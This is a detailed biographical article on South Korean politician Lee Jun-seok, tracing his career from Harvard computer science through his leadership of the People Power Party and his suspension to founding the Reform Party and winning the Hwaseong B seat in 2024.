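# Lee Jun-seok: career from Harvard computer science to leading South Korea's Reform Party

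## Education, start-up work and the first ten years in politics, 2003–2020

Lee Jun-seok, born in Seoul in 1985, is a South Korean politician who represents Hwaseong B, south of the capital, in the National Assembly, the country's parliament. He led the main conservative party in 2021 and 2022, founded the smaller Reform Party in January 2024 and came third as its candidate in the presidential election of June 2025. He resigned as the Reform Party's leader on 26 August 2026 and, as of December 2026, leads no party but still has his seat.

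### The parties

Two parties dominate South Korean politics: the liberal Democratic Party, to which the current president, Lee Jae Myung (no relation), belongs, and the conservative People Power Party, or PPP. The PPP has changed its name four times since 2012. It was the Grand National Party until February 2012, when it became Saenuri. In 2017, after the fall of a conservative president, it became the Liberty Korea Party. In February 2020 it merged with some smaller groups to form the United Future Party, and it took its present name that September. Lee Jun-seok belonged to the party under every name except Liberty Korea.

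Lee entered politics as an outsider appointed to a party's emergency committee. Korean parties often form these committees when a leader resigns or loses the party's confidence. A chair and a handful of appointed members run the party until it elects a new leader. Members need not be lawmakers or have any political experience, and a party in trouble often wants a few who have none.

### Harvard

Lee went to Seoul Science High School, a selective state school for gifted students. In Harvard Magazine's *Lee Junseok Wants to Remake Korean Politics*, he said he chose it more for its elite reputation than out of a passion for science. In 2003 he gave up a place to study mathematics at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, when Harvard accepted him. A Korean government scholarship for science and technology students paid his full tuition.

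In his first year at Harvard, Lee took a job with the university's IT service, fixing computers in the basement of the Science Center alongside some of Facebook's cofounders. He says their excitement led him to study computer science and economics, and he expected to work in the tech industry.

His favourite courses were in other departments, government and East Asian studies. Lee had grown up with the idea that Park Chung Hee was a conservative hero. Park ruled South Korea from 1963 to 1979 and drove its industrialization while suppressing opposition. Steven Levitsky, a professor of government, compared him to Lenin, saying that both men put the interests of the state above individual rights and relied on central economic planning. Lee traces his own politics to about this time. He began to see the division between Korean conservatives who honour the industrializers and liberals who honour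 the democracy movement as a leftover from the twentieth century. He came to describe his alternative as classical liberalism, with a small state and individual rights ahead of collective benefit. He also names Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention as an influence. Fellow students passed it around on their iPods, and he says it taught him "that a person's speech can have a big impact on society".

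This is a politician's account of his own formation, given some twenty years later, and it is unusually tidy. There is some evidence, though, that he was thinking about politics early. *From 'Park Geun-hye Kids' to Party Leader*, a June 2021 profile by the reporter Park Cheol-eung, describes an essay in which Lee used the Chinese leader Hu Jintao, a hydraulic engineer by training, as his example. Lee wrote that in the East, people who manage water well become political leaders, and that as a science high school graduate he hoped to be that kind of leader. He made a similar argument in 2025, telling voters that engineers and scientists were leading the world while South Korea left its politics to lawyers.

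That appeal comes from his campaign booklet, *제21대 대통령선거 책자형 선거공보*, which went out to voters before the presidential election. Its personal data section lists his university education as one entry, "Computer Science/Economics AB", from September 2003 to June 2007. AB is Harvard's abbreviation for its bachelor of arts. The biographical sheet on Lee from AMCHAM Korea, the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea, also lists a single bachelor's degree. Some online biographies wrongly list two degrees, a BA and a separate bachelor's in computer science. Lee speaks of a double major, which means two subjects within one degree.

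### The dispute over the degree

Some of Lee's opponents deny that he earned his Harvard degree. The most persistent is Jeon Han-gil (legal name Jeon Yu-gwan), a former history instructor who became a hardline conservative YouTuber. Jeon and another YouTuber, Kim Young-yoon, said they could not believe that Lee had studied both computer science and economics at Harvard. Lee and Jeon also disagree about alleged voter fraud, which they debated in a live stream with no time limit in February 2026.

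On 6 April 2026 Lee answered on a talk programme of the South Korean broadcaster CBS (Christian Broadcasting System). According to The Financial News' *Lee Jun-seok livestreams Harvard graduation proof, then targets Jeon Han-gil* (2026), he used a laptop that CBS had prepared, logged in to Harvard's alumni site with a password and a biometric check, and downloaded his transcript on air. He then explained that the record names him as Jun Seok Andy Lee because his professors had trouble with his Korean name, that Quincy House is the dormitory where he lived, and that "CS/Econ" is his field of study.

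It is hard to see what more Lee could have done in a radio studio, where he used a computer that was not his and people watched as the file came from the university's own system. Harvard's alumni magazine also prints his name with the class year '07, as it does for graduates. Jeon asked for a diploma with an apostille, a certificate that authorities in one country issue so that a document will be accepted in another. An apostille would add a formal layer of verification, but its absence is not evidence of forgery, and Lee had by then published his diploma, his transcript and images of the alumni site.

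The dispute has since become a criminal case. On 6 November 2026 Lee wrote on Facebook that police had sent Jeon's case to prosecutors with a recommendation to indict. The Korea Daily's *Harvard Degree* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had meant to ask for no punishment if Jeon admitted the facts, but changed his mind when Jeon would not. His decision matters legally because Korean prosecutors cannot pursue a defamation charge against the victim's stated wish.

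The status of the case is less clear than Lee's post suggests. Son Ki-young (2026) reports in *처벌 원한다"…전한길 봐주려고 했다가 마음 바꾼 정치인 글*, on the news site Wikitree, that Seoul police sent a group of cases against Jeon to the Seoul Central prosecution office on 30 October. One concerned his claim that North Korea was involved in the pro-democracy uprising of May 1980, and another concerned his advertising of a health supplement as if it were medicine. There was also a defamation charge, but Son does not connect it to the Harvard story, so Lee is the only source for the police recommendation on that point.

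In a new broadcast, Jeon said that Lee had got into Harvard on a recommendation from Roh Moo-hyun, the liberal president who took office in 2003, instead of by examination. Lee replied on 14 November that his diploma had been public for more than ten years, asked why and how he would have obtained a letter from Roh, and said he would file another criminal complaint on Monday 16 November. *이준석 "노무현 대통령 추천서로 하버드 입학?"⋯전한길 추가 고소 예고* (Kim Hyo-jin, 2026), published on the site iNews24, covered this announcement, which is the latest known step in the dispute. No report of a new complaint or an indictment had appeared by early December.

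### Software, Edushare and Classe Studio

After graduating in 2007, Lee returned to South Korea for his military service. The country lets some men with technical skills work for an approved company instead of serving as ordinary conscripts, and Lee spent three years as a developer at Innotive, a start-up that made image-browsing software. This is why his 2025 booklet lists his military record as army private, the lowest rank, with service completed.

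While still at Innotive, he started Edushare, a non-profit whose volunteers taught mathematics for free to children from poor families, and served as its lead teacher. In August 2011, with money from a government programme for new ventures, he founded Classe Studio, which developed personalized tutoring software and applications for training at work. According to *Who is Lee Jun-seok?*, a Korea Times profile from the 2025 campaign, he was chief executive until the conservative party recruited him, which would mean he ran the company for less than five months before entering politics. He had also worked as a paid programmer for three years, which is rare among Korean politicians, but he had little time to build a record in business.

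### Park Geun-hye's emergency committee

The Grand National Party lost the Seoul mayor's office in a by-election in October 2011. Younger voters had turned against the party, and its leader resigned in December, four months before a general election. The party then put Park Geun-hye, the daughter of Park Chung Hee and its most likely presidential candidate, in charge as chair of an emergency committee.

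Park had already met Lee in November, when she visited Edushare and talked with him for two hours. The Korea Times attributes her choice to the outspoken opinions he posted on social media, while Park Cheol-eung writes that she picked him personally and had to work to persuade him. Both can be true, and he was clearly useful to her as a Harvard graduate with a charity and a start-up in a party short of young people. At the end of December she presented him as one of the committee's eleven members. He was 26. Reports that give his age as 27 use the traditional Korean count, in which a child is one at birth and everyone gains a year on New Year's Day.

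Lee joined a committee of the Grand National Party, which became the Saenuri Party in February 2012 while the committee was running it. AMCHAM Korea calls it a Saenuri committee and dates his membership from February to May 2012, which omits his first weeks, when his appointment made news. The same committee served before and after the name change, until the party chose a regular leadership in May.

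Lee mostly talked in the role, and his remarks drew attention. At the start he announced, "I didn't come here to work part-time on Twitter," and promised to say whatever needed saying. He was soon criticizing the chair, Park Geun-hye, to her face. He told her that she kept invoking "the people" but her listeners felt nothing, and said, "Please stop repeating textbook stories." Journalists enjoyed this, but some in the party asked whether even kids were doing politics now. Ten years later, Park Cheol-eung judged that Lee's actual role had been minimal, and recorded the view that he was a decoration for a party that wanted to look young.

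These accounts don't attribute any of the committee's decisions to Lee, but he seems to have played a larger part in what followed. When Park ran for president in 2012, he advised her on reaching young voters. According to Harvard Magazine, he also helped promote a campaign built around "individual happiness", whereas the party had usually emphasized the good of the nation. Park won, and Lee came out of the year with a national audience and a nickname, "Park Geun-hye kid", that he would spend some time trying to shed. In 2014 he chaired an innovation committee for Saenuri, which was another appointed post, and he had not yet run for office.

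### Nowon C, and the break with Park

Lee first ran for the National Assembly in April 2016, as Saenuri's candidate in Nowon C, a district in north-east Seoul that includes Sanggye-dong, where he had spent part of his childhood. The incumbent was Ahn Cheol-soo, a software entrepreneur with presidential ambitions who had just founded a centrist party. Ahn held the seat easily, and Lee took 31.32% of the vote.

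That autumn an influence-peddling scandal engulfed President Park, and Lee supported her impeachment. He has not changed his view since. Campaigning for the party leadership in 2021, he told members, many of them still loyal to Park, that he was grateful to her for bringing him into politics but that "the impeachment was justified". He left Saenuri over the issue in 2016 with a group around Yoo Seong-min, a lawmaker for whom he had once interned. They set up the Bareun Party, a centre-right rival, and Lee joined its Supreme Council, the leadership board of a Korean party. Park Cheol-eung's profile states that Lee went directly to the Bareunmirae Party during the impeachment crisis, but that party was not formed until February 2018, when Bareun merged with Ahn's party. The merger put Lee in the same party as Ahn, who had beaten him.

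Ahn had given up the Nowon seat in 2017 to run for president, and the district held a by-election in June 2018. Lee ran for Bareunmirae and got 27.23% of the vote, his worst result, losing to the Democratic Party's Kim Sung-hwan. Some profiles, including one in The Korea Times, omit this defeat and give his total as two.

Lee joined Bareunmirae's Supreme Council in September 2018. AMCHAM Korea lists him in that post until May 2020, but this cannot be right because he had changed parties twice more by then. In early 2020 he followed Yoo into the short-lived New Conservative Party, which in February joined the merger that formed the United Future Party. He was then back in the main conservative party after a little over three years away, and he took a seat on its Supreme Council that was reserved for younger politicians.

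Television kept him in public view throughout this period. He appeared on political debates and entertainment shows, and built a reputation as a quick, abrasive commentator who was willing to criticize his own side. He also made symbolic gestures. After a taxi driver set himself on fire at the National Assembly, Lee obtained a taxi licence and drove twelve hours a day through March and April 2019. Later that year he travelled to Hong Kong to support the protests against a proposed law on extradition to China, and he criticized both main Korean parties for their caution. He argued that individual rights in Hong Kong mattered more than South Korea's trade with China. This is the clearest example from these years of how his classical liberalism, which he traces to Harvard, led him to a position that neither big party wanted.

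In April 2020 he ran in Nowon C a third time and lost to Kim again, with 44.36% of the vote. His share rose 17 points from 2018, partly because he was now the main conservative candidate in a nearly two-way race. In 2018 he had split the conservative vote with a Liberty Korea candidate, and in 2016 he had run against a national figure from a third party. The 2020 result was still respectable for a Seoul district that leaned Democratic, in a year when the Democrats won nationally by a landslide.

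By the age of 35, Lee had lost all three elections he had run in. Koreans count a lawmaker's experience in terms served, so his critics called him a "zero-term" politician. The label still applied when the PPP elected him its leader fourteen months after the third defeat.

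## Leading the People Power Party and losing the post, 2021–2022

A year after his third defeat in Nowon, Lee ran new media for Oh Se-hoon, the PPP's candidate for mayor of Seoul. The by-election on 7 April 2021 was held to replace the Democrat Park Won-soon, who had died by suicide in July 2020 while facing an allegation of sexual harassment.

### Oh Se-hoon's campaign

With a former lawmaker, Lee Jae-young, he set up a "2030 Citizen Campaign Group", named after voters in their twenties and thirties, which let young members of the public speak from Oh's campaign truck. Some people in the campaign disliked using unvetted speakers, and Lee said he would take full responsibility, according to Han Seung-gon's *I am a 20-something with no experience*. The Democratic candidate, Park Young-sun, had just attributed her poor showing among people in their twenties to their having less experience of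 history. The risk paid off at a rally on 28 March, when a young job seeker introduced himself as one of the inexperienced and explained why he was voting for Oh. Park's side then presented a graduate student, who turned out to have been a spokesperson for the Democrats' student committee.

Oh won by 57.5% to 39.18% and carried all 25 of the city's districts, according to Bahk (2021). In the exit poll, 72.5% of men under 30 backed Oh and 22.2% backed Park. Among women of the same age, Park led by 44% to 40.9%, and another 15.1% chose minor candidates, several of whom ran as feminists, as Lee Ji-hye reported in *Voters in their 20s split over gender lines*.

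Two days after the vote, Lee explained the result in a Facebook post. He wrote that the Democrats had underestimated young men and concentrated on feminism, and that until they stopped, they would never win those men back, even with cash, cheaper subway fares or free mobile data. Kang Juhee's *If the ruling party does not stop the distorted 'gender division'* quotes the post at length. The poll only partly supports him, because it shows a wide gap between young men and young women but not why the men voted as they did. Housing prices and a land speculation scandal were also hurting the Democrats with everyone. According to Han, the young people who spoke at Oh's rallies mostly talked about unfairness and anxiety over their future. Lee still used his explanation in his campaign for the party leadership.

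### The leadership vote

He declared his candidacy on 20 May. According to Park Jun-i's *Lee Jun-seok, Who Declared Candidacy, Says "Must Not Be Cowardly"*, he called the Seoul victory undeserved in his speech and warned that the party would lose its new young voters unless it changed. He had no campaign office and travelled by subway with a small team. His main rivals were Na Kyung-won and Joo Ho-young, both former floor leaders (heads of a party's group in the National Assembly).

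A preliminary round in late May cut eight candidates to five, giving equal weight to party members and the general public. Lee came first overall. Na Ju-seok and Geum Bo-ryeong noted in *Lee Jun-seok, No.1 in Public Support Ratings* that he led with the public, while Na Kyung-won led with the members. Members' votes counted for more in the final round, which gave the party vote a weight of 70% and the opinion poll 30%.

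The party announced the result on 11 June. Na again won the party vote, with 61,077 of the 149,194 ballots to Lee's 55,820, but Lee won the poll by more than two to one.

| Candidate | Party vote (70%) | Opinion poll (30%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Jun-seok | 37.41% | 58.76% | 43.82% |
| Na Kyung-won | 40.94% | 28.27% | 37.14% |

Party votes counted for 70% of the result and the poll for 30%. Lee took 37.41% of the party vote and 58.76% in the poll, for a weighted total of 43.82 (26.19 + 17.63) to Na's 37.14 (28.66 + 8.48). Na's 3.5-point lead among party voters shrank to about 2.5 points after weighting, while Lee's 30.5-point lead in the poll still gave him more than 9. With these scores, he would have won under any rule that gave the poll more than about a tenth of the weight. The 93,392 "votes" in Kim Mi-na's *Lee Jun-seok becomes new leader of People Power Party* combine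 his 55,820 ballots with his poll share converted into votes, so they don't represent that many people.

Lee did well among party members as well as the public. Before the vote, *Lee Jun-seok, Will He Really Become the Leader* gave a breakdown of the dues-paying members, who made up 84% of the electorate. Only 11.6% were under 40, 42% were 60 or older, and more than half lived in the conservative south-east. To get 37% from these voters against two former floor leaders, Lee must have had a lot of support from members much older than him. A poll that week had him ahead of Na Kyung-won among the over-60s, by 39.3% to 27.4%. In *The People Power Party's Choice is a 30s Party Leader*, the analyst Um Kyung-young attributed the result to conservative voters' strong desire to regain power.

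At 36, Lee was the youngest person ever to lead a major South Korean party. His two-year term was due to end in June 2023.

### Merit, quotas and the candidate exam

Lee had set out his ideas two years earlier in his book *Fair Competition*. He argued that a capable minority can change the world and that he would accept being called an elitist for saying so. He thought quotas for women deepen inequality because they give one group a political and economic preference. In *Why meritocracy?*, Kim Won-bae (2021) explained why this appealed to people who had few opportunities themselves. Many young Koreans had watched well-connected families use faked certificates to get their children into elite schools, and they preferred a contest with strict rules to one that insiders could fix.

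Critics replied that fair rules do not produce fair results when competitors start from different places. The commentator Jin Joong-kwon pointed out that South Korea had no official system of discrimination against women, so in that sense Lee already had the open competition he wanted. The results were still unequal, which was why other rich countries used quotas, Jin said in Asia Economy's *Jin Joong-kwon criticizes Lee Jun-seok, who opposes quota system*. Lee's answer, given to women in a party training programme, was that they and the young would hold their own once competition was really fair. That prediction doesn't explain the unequal results Jin described.

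Na made a more personal objection, saying that Lee had benefited from a special nomination for young candidates in 2020 and was now "kicking away the ladder", as Lee Hyun-ju reported in *Na Kyung-won to Lee Jun-seok on 'Abolish All Quotas'*. She had a point, since he also owed his first party post and his 2020 seat on the Supreme Council largely to his youth. He could still be right about quotas, but his own career is a poor example of succeeding without them.

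Lee's best-known proposal as leader was an exam for anyone who wanted to stand for the PPP in the local elections of June 2022. He first described it as a test of data interpretation, reading, presentation and computer skills, including Excel. He said that everyone would have to take it, even the sitting mayors of Seoul and Busan, and that people who failed could try again. Jung Da-min's *Young leader's nomination exam plan raises question* (2021) reports that Jang Hye-young, a lawmaker from the small left-wing Justice Party, asked what Excel had to do with fitness for office and said that the choice belonged to voters. Kim Jae-won, who sat on the PPP's Supreme Council with Lee, opposed the exam on similar grounds.

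The party held the exam, called the People Power Aptitude Test (PPAT), on 17 April 2022. About 4,500 people took it at 19 centres, and Lee sat it too. They had an hour to answer 30 multiple-choice questions on eight subjects, including election law, the party's own rules, North Korea policy and data interpretation. According to Asia Economy's *Controversy Sparked by the 'Gongjik Huboja Gicho Jagyeok Pyeongga' Abolition Proposal*, candidates on the party lists for provincial and big-city councils needed at least 70 points out of 100, and those on the lists for smaller local councils needed 60. Candidates running in council districts had no pass mark and received a bonus of up to 10% in the selection process. Candidates for mayor and governor were exempt.

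The exam was much narrower than the one Lee had announced. But it did cover council candidates, whose selection depended most on personal favour because the local party chairs who pick them answer to almost nobody. The political commentator Lee Jong-hoon told Lim Juhyung, for *People Power Party 공개 'PPAT' Candidate Qualification Test*, that the exam could be a start towards replacing closed-door nominations with a system, but he doubted that the questions suited the job. Lee Jun-seok also kept quotas to a minimum in those elections. According to Asia Economy's *Lee Jun-seok "No Quotas for Women and Youth"*, the PPP applied only the legal requirement of at least one woman among its council candidates in each district.

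### The gender ministry and the charge of exploiting resentment

In July 2021, a month into his term, Lee backed a recent proposal by two of the party's presidential hopefuls, Yoo Seong-min and Ha Tae-keung, to abolish the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family, saying he had always held the same view. He also called for abolishing the Ministry of Unification, which handles relations with North Korea, and asked whoever won the party's nomination to promise to close both. According to Jung's *Should 'underperforming' ministries be abolished?* (2021), he argued that the government should be smaller and that the gender ministry was incapable of achieving equality and "just carries out campaigns".

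Some of the sharpest objections to the proposal to abolish the Ministry of Gender Equality came from women in Lee's own party. Lawmaker Yoon Hee-sook agreed that the ministry had lost public favour but asked who would take over the work that no other ministry did well. Jo Su-jin of the Supreme Council called the proposal divisive politics. Lee told reporters that the party was not giving up on policies for women. He said it was time to judge the ministry's methods after twenty years, and that conflict between the sexes had grown sharply in the last ten, as Park Jun-i reported in *Lee Jun-seok on Yoon Hee-sook's 'Abolish Ministry of Gender Equality' Criticism*. This argument is weak because conflict can grow for reasons unrelated to the ministry's work.

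Lee makes a better case in the Harvard Magazine profile, where he says that preferences for women made sense when families put boys' education first, but that such preferences are no longer justified. Women overtook men in college enrolment in 2008, and men in their twenties have recently had a higher unemployment rate than women. His critics usually cite the pay gap. Women earned 31.5% less than men in 2020, the widest gap in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Jung's *Fate of gender equality ministry back in limbo* (2022). Both claims can be true, because Lee's figures describe people starting out and the pay gap covers workers of all ages. Much of the gap develops later, when nearly half of women leave their jobs after having a child. Lee accepts that this is a problem, but prefers measures such as subsidized child care near workplaces to benefits for women as a group.

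The more serious charge against Lee is that he exploited anti-feminist feeling among young men. Cha Jae-won, a professor at the Catholic University of Pusan, told Jung that Lee was among the first to notice it, and that he used it to win the leadership and then to help the party's presidential candidate. Critics cite Lee's claim that novels and films encourage young women to "develop an unfounded victim mentality", and his description of feminist politics as "blowfish poison", which The Christian Science Monitor's *South Korea's 'election of misogyny' sparks debate* quotes. They also cite his part in a May 2021 dispute over a poster from the retailer GS, which showed a thumb and forefinger about to pick up a sausage. Men online decided that the gesture was a hidden feminist insult, and Lee joined in, objecting that nobody picks up a grilled hot dog by hand, as Asia Economy's *Jin Joong-kwon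 "Lee Jun-seok Party Leader?* recounts.

Lee replies that he argues for individuals and fair competition. In his acceptance speech he attacked stereotypes, saying that pressing "femininity" on women was a kind of violence against their individuality. His views on quotas follow from his general position, and he had published them before the 2021 elections. The poster is harder to defend on those grounds because it had nothing to do with competition or any policy, but it appealed to the *idaenam*, Korean shorthand for men in their twenties, in the month he entered the leadership race.

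### Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign and the two elections of 2022

The PPP's candidate for the March 2022 presidential election was Yoon Suk Yeol, a former prosecutor general who had joined the party only in July 2021. He and Lee quarrelled over who was running the campaign. On the evening of 29 November Lee posted on Facebook, "If that is the case, this is it," followed by a smiling face and a thumbs-down. He then left Seoul, stopped answering his phone and avoided the press for four days. He complained that Yoon's people ignored him although he led the party. Yoon went to meet him in the south-eastern city of Ulsan on 3 December, and they made up.

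Less than three weeks after their first reconciliation, on 21 December, Lee gave up his campaign posts following a clash with Jo Su-jin. Yoon's ratings fell, and in early January Yoon dissolved his campaign committee and reconciled with Lee a second time. A day later Yoon posted a one-line promise to abolish the gender ministry. His head of policy, Won Hee-ryong, said on the radio that his office had not written it and that he had not known about it beforehand. Sim Sang-jung, the Justice Party's candidate, blamed Yoon's reunion with Lee, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon "Anything done for the nation and society*. The timing and Won's surprise suggest that she was right about Lee's influence, and Lee had been asking for this promise since July. Kim Arin (2025), in *Lee Jun-seok promises 'no-strings-attached' Kim Jong-un summit if elected*, calls Lee the mastermind of the pledge.

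Yoon won on 9 March with 48.56% of the vote. He beat the Democrat Lee Jae Myung by 0.73 percentage points, the narrowest margin since direct presidential elections returned in 1987. Among voters under 30, Yoon got 59% of the men and 34% of the women.

Lee's party immediately began to argue about whether he had helped. He had predicted a win by as much as ten points because he thought young women were less likely to vote and would split between Lee Jae Myung and Sim, according to *Exit poll young women fought back against incels*, a Blue Roof Politics newsletter hostile to him. The split was smaller than he expected. Many young women wrote online that they preferred Sim but had voted for Lee Jae Myung to stop Yoon, and Sim received about 1.2 billion won in donations overnight after the vote. Kwon Seong-dong, a lawmaker close to Yoon, defended Lee Jun-seok by asking when a conservative party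 had ever had the support of people in their twenties and thirties, as Na Yeeun reported in *Kwon Seong-dong, a 'Yun Core Faction' Supporting Lee Jun-seok*.

With a margin this small, Yoon probably needed the young men. A less abrasive campaign might have kept most of them and lost fewer women, but the exit polls can't show whether it would have. The gender gap also predated Lee's leadership. In April 2021, young men in Seoul were 32 points more likely than young women to vote for Oh.

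The PPP won the local elections of 1 June much more easily. Three weeks after Yoon took office, it took 12 of the 17 posts for big-city mayors and provincial governors. Lee had now led the party to victory in two national elections in three months, but it suspended him five weeks later.

### Suspension and removal

In December 2021, Hover Lab, a far-right YouTube channel, alleged that a businessman had provided Lee with sexual services as a bribe in 2013. Lee denied it and took legal action against the channel. The PPP at first declined to open disciplinary proceedings, but changed course after Hover Lab released an audio recording that the channel said confirmed its story. In April 2022 the ethics committee took up the case, the first disciplinary proceedings against a sitting leader of the main conservative party.

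On 8 July the committee suspended Lee's party membership for six months. It had considered whether he and his aide Kim Cheol-geun tried to suppress evidence. Kim had met a man who knew about the allegation and had signed a promise of 700 million won in investment. Lee said he had known nothing of this. The committee did not believe him, ruled that he had breached a member's duty to maintain dignity, and suspended Kim for two years. Several later profiles, including Harvard Magazine's, give the bribery accusation itself as a ground for Lee's suspension, but the committee made no finding on whether the events of 2013 had taken place.

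Lee was still party leader but could not act as one, so Kwon Seong-dong stood in for him. In late July a press photographer captured a text message on Kwon's phone in which Yoon complained about a leader who kept attacking his own side. Members of the Supreme Council began to resign, and the party declared an emergency. On 9 August its national committee, a large assembly of party representatives, appointed Joo Ho-young as chair of an emergency committee. Under party rules, this automatically ended Lee's leadership ten months early. Four days later, in tears, Lee told a press conference that he was ashamed of having sold dog meat as lamb. He was referring to Yoon, using a Korean idiom for passing off bad goods as good ones.

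Lee also went to court, and on 26 August the Seoul Southern District Court barred Joo from acting as chair until a full trial. The ruling did not affect Lee's suspension, although some summaries say the court overturned it. The judges found that the party had not been in an emergency, because it had an acting leader and its Supreme Council could still do its work. In their view, some council members had manufactured the emergency to change the leadership.

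The PPP responded by amending its rules so that an emergency included the resignation of at least four of the five elected members of the Supreme Council, which had already happened. On 8 September the party appointed a second emergency committee, under Chung Jin-suk. Lee had won his challenge to the first committee and challenged this one too. On 6 October the same court found no defect in the appointment under the amended rules, and Lee never got his post back.

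Hours later, on 7 October, the ethics committee added a year to his suspension, this time for his remarks about Yoon and the party. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee Jun-seok* (2025) translates the offending dog-meat idiom more politely as "wolf in sheep's clothing". The suspension would now end in January 2024, three months before the next general election and late for anyone seeking the party's nomination. The PPP lifted the suspension early, in November 2023, but Lee left the party the following month.

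### The police and the prosecutors

Police investigated Lee separately from the party. On 20 September 2022 they decided not to refer him to prosecutors over the alleged bribe, mainly because the time limit for prosecuting events of 2013 had passed. On 13 October they also declined to refer him for instigating the destruction of evidence, the matter over which the party's ethics committee had suspended him in July, citing a lack of proof.

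On the same day, however, police sent prosecutors a false accusation case against Lee. In South Korea it is a crime to file a criminal complaint that one knows to be untrue, and Lee had filed one against Hover Lab for defamation. Although the alleged bribe was too old to prosecute, he could still be charged over this complaint if the channel's story was true. Prosecutors dropped the case for insufficient evidence in September 2024, almost two years later.

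In his interview with Kim Arin in March 2025, Lee said that the PPP had wrongfully accused him and "never once apologized".

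## The Reform Party, the Hwaseong seat and the presidential election, 2023–2025

In October 2023, six months before a general election, the PPP lost a by-election for head of Seoul's Gangseo district. It then made several reforms, including ending Lee's suspension on 2 November.

### Leaving the PPP

Lee did not treat the gesture as a reconciliation. On 19 November he said he would start a new party unless President Yoon changed his way of doing politics by the end of the year, which he did not expect Yoon to do, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-PPP leader Lee vows to form new party 'if Yoon doesn't change'* (2023). He set the deadline for 27 December, twelve years to the day after Park Geun-hye recruited him. One of his conditions for staying was that Yoon meet the families of those killed in the October 2022 Itaewon crowd crush.

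Lee announced his departure at a restaurant in Sanggye-dong, in his old Nowon constituency. The Korea Times (2023) quotes him as asking why politicians still spoke "a swordsman's language" almost two years after the presidential election. He seems to have meant Yoon and Han Dong-hoon, both former prosecutors. Han had become the PPP's interim leader that week. Lee also attacked the government's plans for pensions and medical school places. He said most politicians could not solve such problems because their careers would be over within ten years.

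He had personal reasons too, since Yoon's allies had driven him out of the leadership in 2022. But he may have had a chance to return to a senior role. Sarah Kim (2023) reports in *Lee Jun-seok bolts PPP to create new party ahead of general elections* that Lee claimed a senior figure in the party had offered him the chair of its election planning committee a few months earlier.

Park Sang-byeong, a professor at Inha University, told The Korea Times that Lee had waited too long because Han now had the public's attention. Park predicted that few would follow Lee and that Lee would eventually have to return to the PPP. Lee has not returned, but few did follow him. His old mentor, Yoo Seong-min, stayed in the PPP, as did Kim Yong-tae, one of his four closest associates. Another of the four, Her Eun-a, lost her seat when she left, because proportional lawmakers forfeit their seats if they quit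 their party.

### A merger that lasted eleven days

A new Korean party needs branches in at least five cities or provinces, each with 1,000 members. By 13 January 2024 Lee's group had five branches and more than 50,000 members, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jun-seok Reform New Party Officially Launches on the 20th*. The founding convention on 20 January elected Lee leader. Her Eun-a, Chun Ha-ram and Lee Ki-in, all allies from the PPP, joined the Supreme Council. Kim Cheol-geun, the aide whom the PPP had suspended along with Lee Jun-seok, became secretary-general.

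Several politicians who were starting parties of their own attended the convention. Kim Chong-in, a former interim leader of the PPP, told them that they would struggle if everyone went their own way but could succeed as a single front, as The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jun-seok Elected as Inaugural Party Leader at Central Party Founding Convention* reported. They took his advice quickly. Hope of Korea, the party of the former Samsung executive Yang Hyang-ja, merged with the Reform Party on 24 January. On 9 February three more groups agreed to join:

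- the New Future Party of Lee Nak-yon, a former prime minister who had left the Democratic Party in January
- New Choice, led by Geum Tae-seop, a former Democratic lawmaker
- Principles and Common Sense, a group of Democratic lawmakers opposed to Lee Jae Myung.

Lee Jun-seok and Lee Nak-yon became joint leaders. They had little in common beyond opposition to the two big parties, and they soon fell out over who would run the election campaign. On 19 February the Supreme Council gave Lee Jun-seok control of campaign policy. Lee Nak-yon pulled out the next day, eleven days after the merger, and took the lawmaker Kim Jong-min with him. Two other former Democrats, Lee Won-wook and Cho Eung-cheon, stayed. Lee Won-wook's decision mattered most later, because he had represented part of Hwaseong for three terms.

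### Military service and subway fares

The party's best-known policies that winter came from Lee, who proposed that women who wanted to join the police or the fire service should first have to serve in the military. South Korea conscripts only men, and Lee argued that the army would need new sources of recruits as the population shrank. Harvard Magazine cites a 2023 survey in which 55% of respondents opposed conscripting women, but Lee's plan would have applied only to women seeking certain jobs. A rule that affects so few women can't do much to fill a shrinking army. The stronger argument for it is fairness to men, who have usually served before they apply.

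He also proposed replacing unlimited free subway travel for people over 65 with a yearly travel voucher worth about $90. Over-65s made up a fifth of the population in 2023 and are projected to make up nearly half by 2072, so the cost of the existing scheme will keep rising. Critics pointed to the high rate of poverty among older Koreans. For a poor pensioner in Seoul who travels every day, the voucher would have run out within weeks. But it would have given something to older people in places without a subway, who get nothing from free rides.

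Lee told Harvard Magazine that he knew both ideas would be unpopular and wanted to raise them "before it's too late". He lost less support over them than a larger party would have, because few older voters or young women backed him to begin with.

### Hwaseong B

Lee declared his candidacy in Hwaseong B on 4 March 2024, 37 days before the election. The district includes Dongtan 2, a new town with many families and employees of Samsung and other technology companies. His party called it the youngest constituency in the country, with more than 40% of its voters under 40. Press reports often give an average voter age of 34.6, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the party's and probably covers all residents, including children.

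His opponents had strong local credentials. The Democratic candidate, Gong Young-woon, was a former president of Hyundai Motor, and the PPP's Han Jung-min had been a semiconductor researcher at Samsung. Lee answered that he could make local problems national issues, and said in The Asia Business Daily's *Bringing Local Issues to the National Stage* that Dongtan's transport and schools were already getting national coverage because he was running there. He also promised to work to bring the town, which was full of corporate researchers, a science high school like the one he had attended.

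Gong started as the favourite in what had been a safe Democratic area. During the campaign he faced allegations that he had given property to his child for improper gain, though he denied doing anything illegal. Lee pressed him on this in debates, toured about 100 apartment complexes and campaigned non-stop for the final 48 hours. The broadcasters' exit poll still put Gong ahead by 43.7% to 40.5%, as Shin reported in *Ex-PPP head leading former Hyundai president in youthful Hwaseong-B District*, but Lee finished ahead of him in the count.

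| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Jun-seok | Reform Party | 51,856 | 42.41% |
| Gong Young-woon | Democratic Party | 48,578 | 39.73% |
| Han Jung-min | PPP | 21,826 | 17.85% |

A constituency seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, with no second round, so Lee could win a three-way race even though more than 57% of voters chose someone else. His vote share was smaller than when he lost Nowon C in 2020.

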